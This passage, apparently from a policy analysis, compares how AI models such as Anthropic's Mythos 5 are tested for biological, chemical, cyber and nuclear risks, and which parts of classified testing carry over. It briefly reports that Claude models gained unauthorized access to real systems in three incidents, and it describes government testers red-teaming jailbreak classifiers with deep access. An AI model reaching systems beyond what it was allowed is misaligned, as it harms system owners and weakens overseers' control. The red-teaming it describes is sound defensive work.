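The result is consistent with Anthropic's reading, but six teams are too few to rule out a moderate advantage for specialists. Every team also had the model, so nobody knows how the same people would have ranked without it.

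Biology clearly fails the condition that outsiders lose little from secrecy. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. Readers can dispute that conclusion because they can see the evidence. In an outside review of the tests on the next model, Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR noted that the newest automated test for this threshold dated from the May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody without a clearance could make a similar observation about NNSA's tests.

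A developer can publish test results without publishing the questions. Ordinary business confidentiality protected the questions in Dyno's tests, and Anthropic could still publish the scores. The tests used genetic sequences that Dyno had never released, so Anthropic could be confident that the model had not seen the answers in training. Dyno had already given one of the tests to 57 people, whose results provided a human comparison.

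### What a classified layer could add to biology

The government still has intelligence that Anthropic cannot get by hiring biologists, such as which groups have tried to get biological weapons and where they got stuck. Anthropic had to guess what a realistic team would look like when it chose a biologist, an operations expert and a language model user. If intelligence showed that real groups usually failed because they were badly organized, a model's help with planning would deserve more attention than its virology score.

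Government scientists may also have unpublished results that show whether an idea works. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not test whether the biological designs Mythos 5 produced would have worked. Cleared scientists could compare some of the designs with results already on file without making anything, which would also reduce the risk of appearing to run a weapons programme.

Anthropic could do this without putting another copy of Claude in a Top Secret cloud. It could run its trials as it does now, with its own questions and participants, and send the transcripts to cleared analysts. The analysts would grade them in a classified system, which would be the only secret step, and send back a short summary that a reviewer had approved. The Biden White House planned something similar in 2024, when it told Homeland Security to supply threat information and help interpret the results of biological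 tests.

The government's grades should supplement the published tests, not replace them. If Anthropic stopped publishing its own evaluations because officials had better information, it would be left with a summary that, as with the nuclear tests, neither its staff nor outsiders could check.

### Chemistry

Chemistry is similar to biology in most respects, but the official lists are more useful. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has three published schedules of chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors monitor. Unlike DOE's classification guides, the lists have to be public, because companies and customs officers use them.

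An AI company could start from the schedules when writing its own list of warning signs, but they would not be enough. The treaty also bans any other toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, because its drafters could not list everything. A classifier that only matched the listed names would flag many students and industrial chemists, and it could not detect intent. Much of the relevant chemistry is also in textbooks and industrial literature.

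The classified material comes mostly from defence work and intelligence. It probably covers which threats current detectors and protective equipment handle badly, and what other countries' programmes have achieved. The United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2023, so it has no chemical counterpart of Los Alamos with staff who design weapons.

Public material matters more than classified material for testing a commercial model. An individual or small group would struggle with ordinary steps that any good chemist understands, and would gain little from a defence laboratory's most advanced findings. Those findings could matter to a state, but a state has its own chemists. A reasonable approach would be to do most of the testing in the open, with a small classified supplement for questions about weaknesses in defences.

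Outside chemists seem able to do this testing well. For the Mythos 5 card, expert testers rated the model's help with chemistry at or near the level of a specialist, higher than the typical rating in biology. Anthropic also compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet, and described the uplift as significant, though most ratings were moderate. The plans looked plausible on paper but faced obstacles in scaling up that the model could not solve.

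The trial was very small, with only ten people. If every chemist with the model had done better than every chemist without it, that would still have been fairly strong evidence that the model helped, because it would happen by chance only once in 120 trials. Anthropic described the difference in words but did not publish the individual scores, so readers cannot tell how close the result came to this.

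The testers also noticed that the model presented made-up quantities as confidently as those it had found in a source. They could tell the difference only by recalculating the numbers. A trained chemist can do that without a clearance, but an uncleared physicist checking an answer about weapon design might not be able to, which is the main reason the case for classified grading is stronger in the nuclear field.

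### Cybersecurity

In June 2026 a US official revealed that a Claude Mythos model had found weaknesses in highly sensitive government computer systems within hours. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the test together, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026). The test was part of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives selected organizations access to Mythos so they can secure important software. The model was probably Mythos Preview, since Mythos 5 had only just come out when the test first became public.

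The official added that the model had not necessarily been able to exploit the weaknesses in that time. After finding a weakness, an attacker would still need to turn it into a working attack, reach a network that may have no outside connection, and avoid being noticed. Senator Mark Warner had described the same test more dramatically at a Senate hearing on June 11, saying that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" and attributing this to the general who heads NSA. The official's account seems more reliable because it is more cautious and specific, although the official was anonymous. NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

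In both the Mythos test and the nuclear one, agencies with secrets used a commercial model in a classified setting, but the secrets were of different kinds. NNSA's testers want to know whether Claude has dangerous knowledge, and the correct answers are classified. In the Mythos test, the secret was how the government systems being tested work and where their weak points are. How to find flaws in software is not classified, and thousands of people do it for a living.

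If the model finds a flaw, the agency can also tell the engineers who run the system. The information is worth much less once they repair it, whereas a sound weapon design stays dangerous for decades. The condition that testers can turn their findings into something useful is easy to meet in cybersecurity, because a repair helps everyone who depends on the system.

If the flaw is in software that the public also uses, NSA could tell the manufacturer, which would protect hospitals and businesses, or keep quiet and use the flaw to spy on foreign governments. The United States has a formal process for deciding between the two. As a tester, NSA has a conflict of interest that NNSA does not, because NNSA has no comparable reason to leave a dangerous answer in a commercial model.

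A company can measure hacking ability without government secrets. Anthropic tests its models on public software, including the Firefox browser, and a computer can usually check whether an attack works. Outsiders can also judge a model's hacking ability. When the administration restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and leaders asked it to reconsider, according to the Associated Press. They wrote that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". No such group could publicly contradict the government about a model's knowledge of weapon design, because anyone who knows the facts has to keep them secret.

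Cyber tests can also cause harm themselves, because the model takes actions on computers, whereas a nuclear test mostly involves asking it questions. A notice added on July 30, 2026 to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) records three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. An agency that runs a cyber test on a classified network has to keep the model from damaging the network or reaching parts outside the test. It would be safer to run everything except a final check on a realistic copy of the system with invented data.

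The NSA's test of AI models' cyber abilities is classified, but the June 2026 executive order lets agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this secrecy with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for sorting AI systems by risk are public.

Some secrecy makes sense here, because developers could train a model on published questions and NSA may want to hide which attacks worry it most. But NSA could prevent such training by keeping the questions private, without classifying anything. It could also publish, at least in general terms, the threshold that brings a model into the programme, so that companies know what standard they have to meet.

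### Testing a safeguard with deep access

CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, have worked with Anthropic in a more open way. They tested the classifiers that Anthropic uses to block attempts to get round Claude's safeguards, including versions for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic gave them much more than a chat window:

- early versions of the classifiers, so that the testers could find weaknesses before customers used them;
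- models with every level of protection, from none to the full set;
- documents on how the safeguards worked, which weaknesses Anthropic already knew about and which requests it prohibited;
- the classifiers' scores, so that the testers could see how close an attempt had come to succeeding.

The testers reported a range of weaknesses, and Anthropic used the findings to strengthen the classifiers. In one case it restructured the safeguards, because fixing only the reported problem would have left similar ones in place. During busy periods, the testers and Anthropic were in touch every day.

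Government testers who find a way around Anthropic's filters can explain it in full to the people who have to fix it. The information is sensitive, but it belongs to Anthropic, and sharing it never requires the testers to confirm a classified fact. After fixing the flaw, the company can also tell the public roughly what was wrong, as Anthropic did. NNSA cannot be this open with Anthropic because the secrets involved in its tests belong to the government.

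This kind of test is narrower than NNSA's. It can show that people can get past a filter, but not whether the information behind it would help them build a weapon. The public account also comes from Anthropic, which did not report how many attempts failed or whether the testers could still get through at the end. In biology the two kinds of test complement each other, since outside experts can judge the information and CAISI can attack the filter.

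CAISI could attack the nuclear classifier in the same way. Its testers have practice simulating users who hide their purpose, which was probably a weak point of the 2025 test. NNSA could share the risk indicators with the testers, who could then disguise NNSA's unclassified example prompts. Anthropic would learn how often the classifier missed a conversation because it was disguised, without anyone revealing nuclear secrets.

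According to NIST's March presentation, CAISI's agreements with companies already allow results to be shared confidentially. The companies also waive the terms of service that would forbid testers from trying to break the models' safeguards. An agency starting work in another field could adopt both provisions with little change.

### Which parts of the nuclear procedure carry over

A shareable list of risk indicators would be useful in every field. In biology and chemistry, a company and its outside experts could write most of the list themselves. The government could add warning signs it knows from investigations, such as how real groups have tried to buy materials. A reviewer would first have to remove anything that identifies a source. Like NNSA's, the list should stay private even if nothing on it is classified.

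Cybersecurity needs a different sort of list, because a security engineer testing her employer's network may ask the same questions as a criminal attacking it. The conversation may not show whether the user has permission, so indicators based on technical subjects would flag many defenders. Anthropic partly avoids the problem by vetting the partners to whom it gives Mythos 5. On Fable 5, classifiers can pass cyber requests to a less capable model.

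Testing with synthetic prompts needs almost no change for these fields, since a company has to protect its users' conversations whatever they are about. The prompts are easier to produce in unclassified fields, where a biologist, for example, can write a realistic dangerous request without asking a classification reviewer. Cybersecurity tests need whole invented sessions on invented networks rather than single prompts, because an AI agent may work for hours and each step can look harmless.

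Independent experts should check the labels in every field, and in fields other than nuclear they can explain their decisions. If a biologist changes a label from benign to concerning, she can tell the engineers why, and they can look for other prompts with the same problem. A company can also ask two experts to label the same prompts separately. If the two agree on only 90 percent of them, a classifier that matches one expert 96 percent of the time may mostly have learned that expert's labeling habits.

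The threshold for flagging nuclear conversations does not carry over to other fields. In the earlier invented example, one nuclear conversation in 10,000 was concerning, and with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, fewer than one flag in 100 was correct. If one cybersecurity conversation in 100 were concerning, about half the flags would be correct at the same error rates. A company might then reasonably act faster on a cybersecurity flag than on a nuclear one, even if the classifiers were equally accurate.

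NNSA may be the hardest part of the arrangement to reproduce, because it has weapons experts, classified systems and reviewers who can clear a list for a company, all under one department. Knowledge of biological threats is spread across the National Institutes of Health, Homeland Security, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. To give a company one approved list of indicators, someone would have to collect contributions from all of them and settle disagreements. CAISI is the natural choice for biology and chemistry, since it chairs the interagency taskforce and already has agreements with the companies, but it would depend on other agencies for nearly all the secret information.

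| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law already defines what is secret. | Yes | Only for information the government owns or controls | Only for information the government owns or controls | Mainly for government systems and methods |
| The government has rare expertise. | Yes | Mostly intelligence on threats | Some, from defence work | Some, but companies have many experts too |
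| The model can enter a classified system without becoming secret. | Yes, as long as it reveals no secrets | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it could damage the system |
| Testers can turn findings into something usable. | Yes, as risk indicators | Yes, usually without a classification review | Yes, usually without a classification review | Yes, as repairs |
| Outsiders lose little by not seeing the test. | Partly | No | No | No, except for tests on government systems |
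| Suitable arrangement | Classified testing, with more published about how it is done | Published tests, with some classified grading | Published tests, with a small classified supplement | Published tests of ability, and classified tests of government systems |
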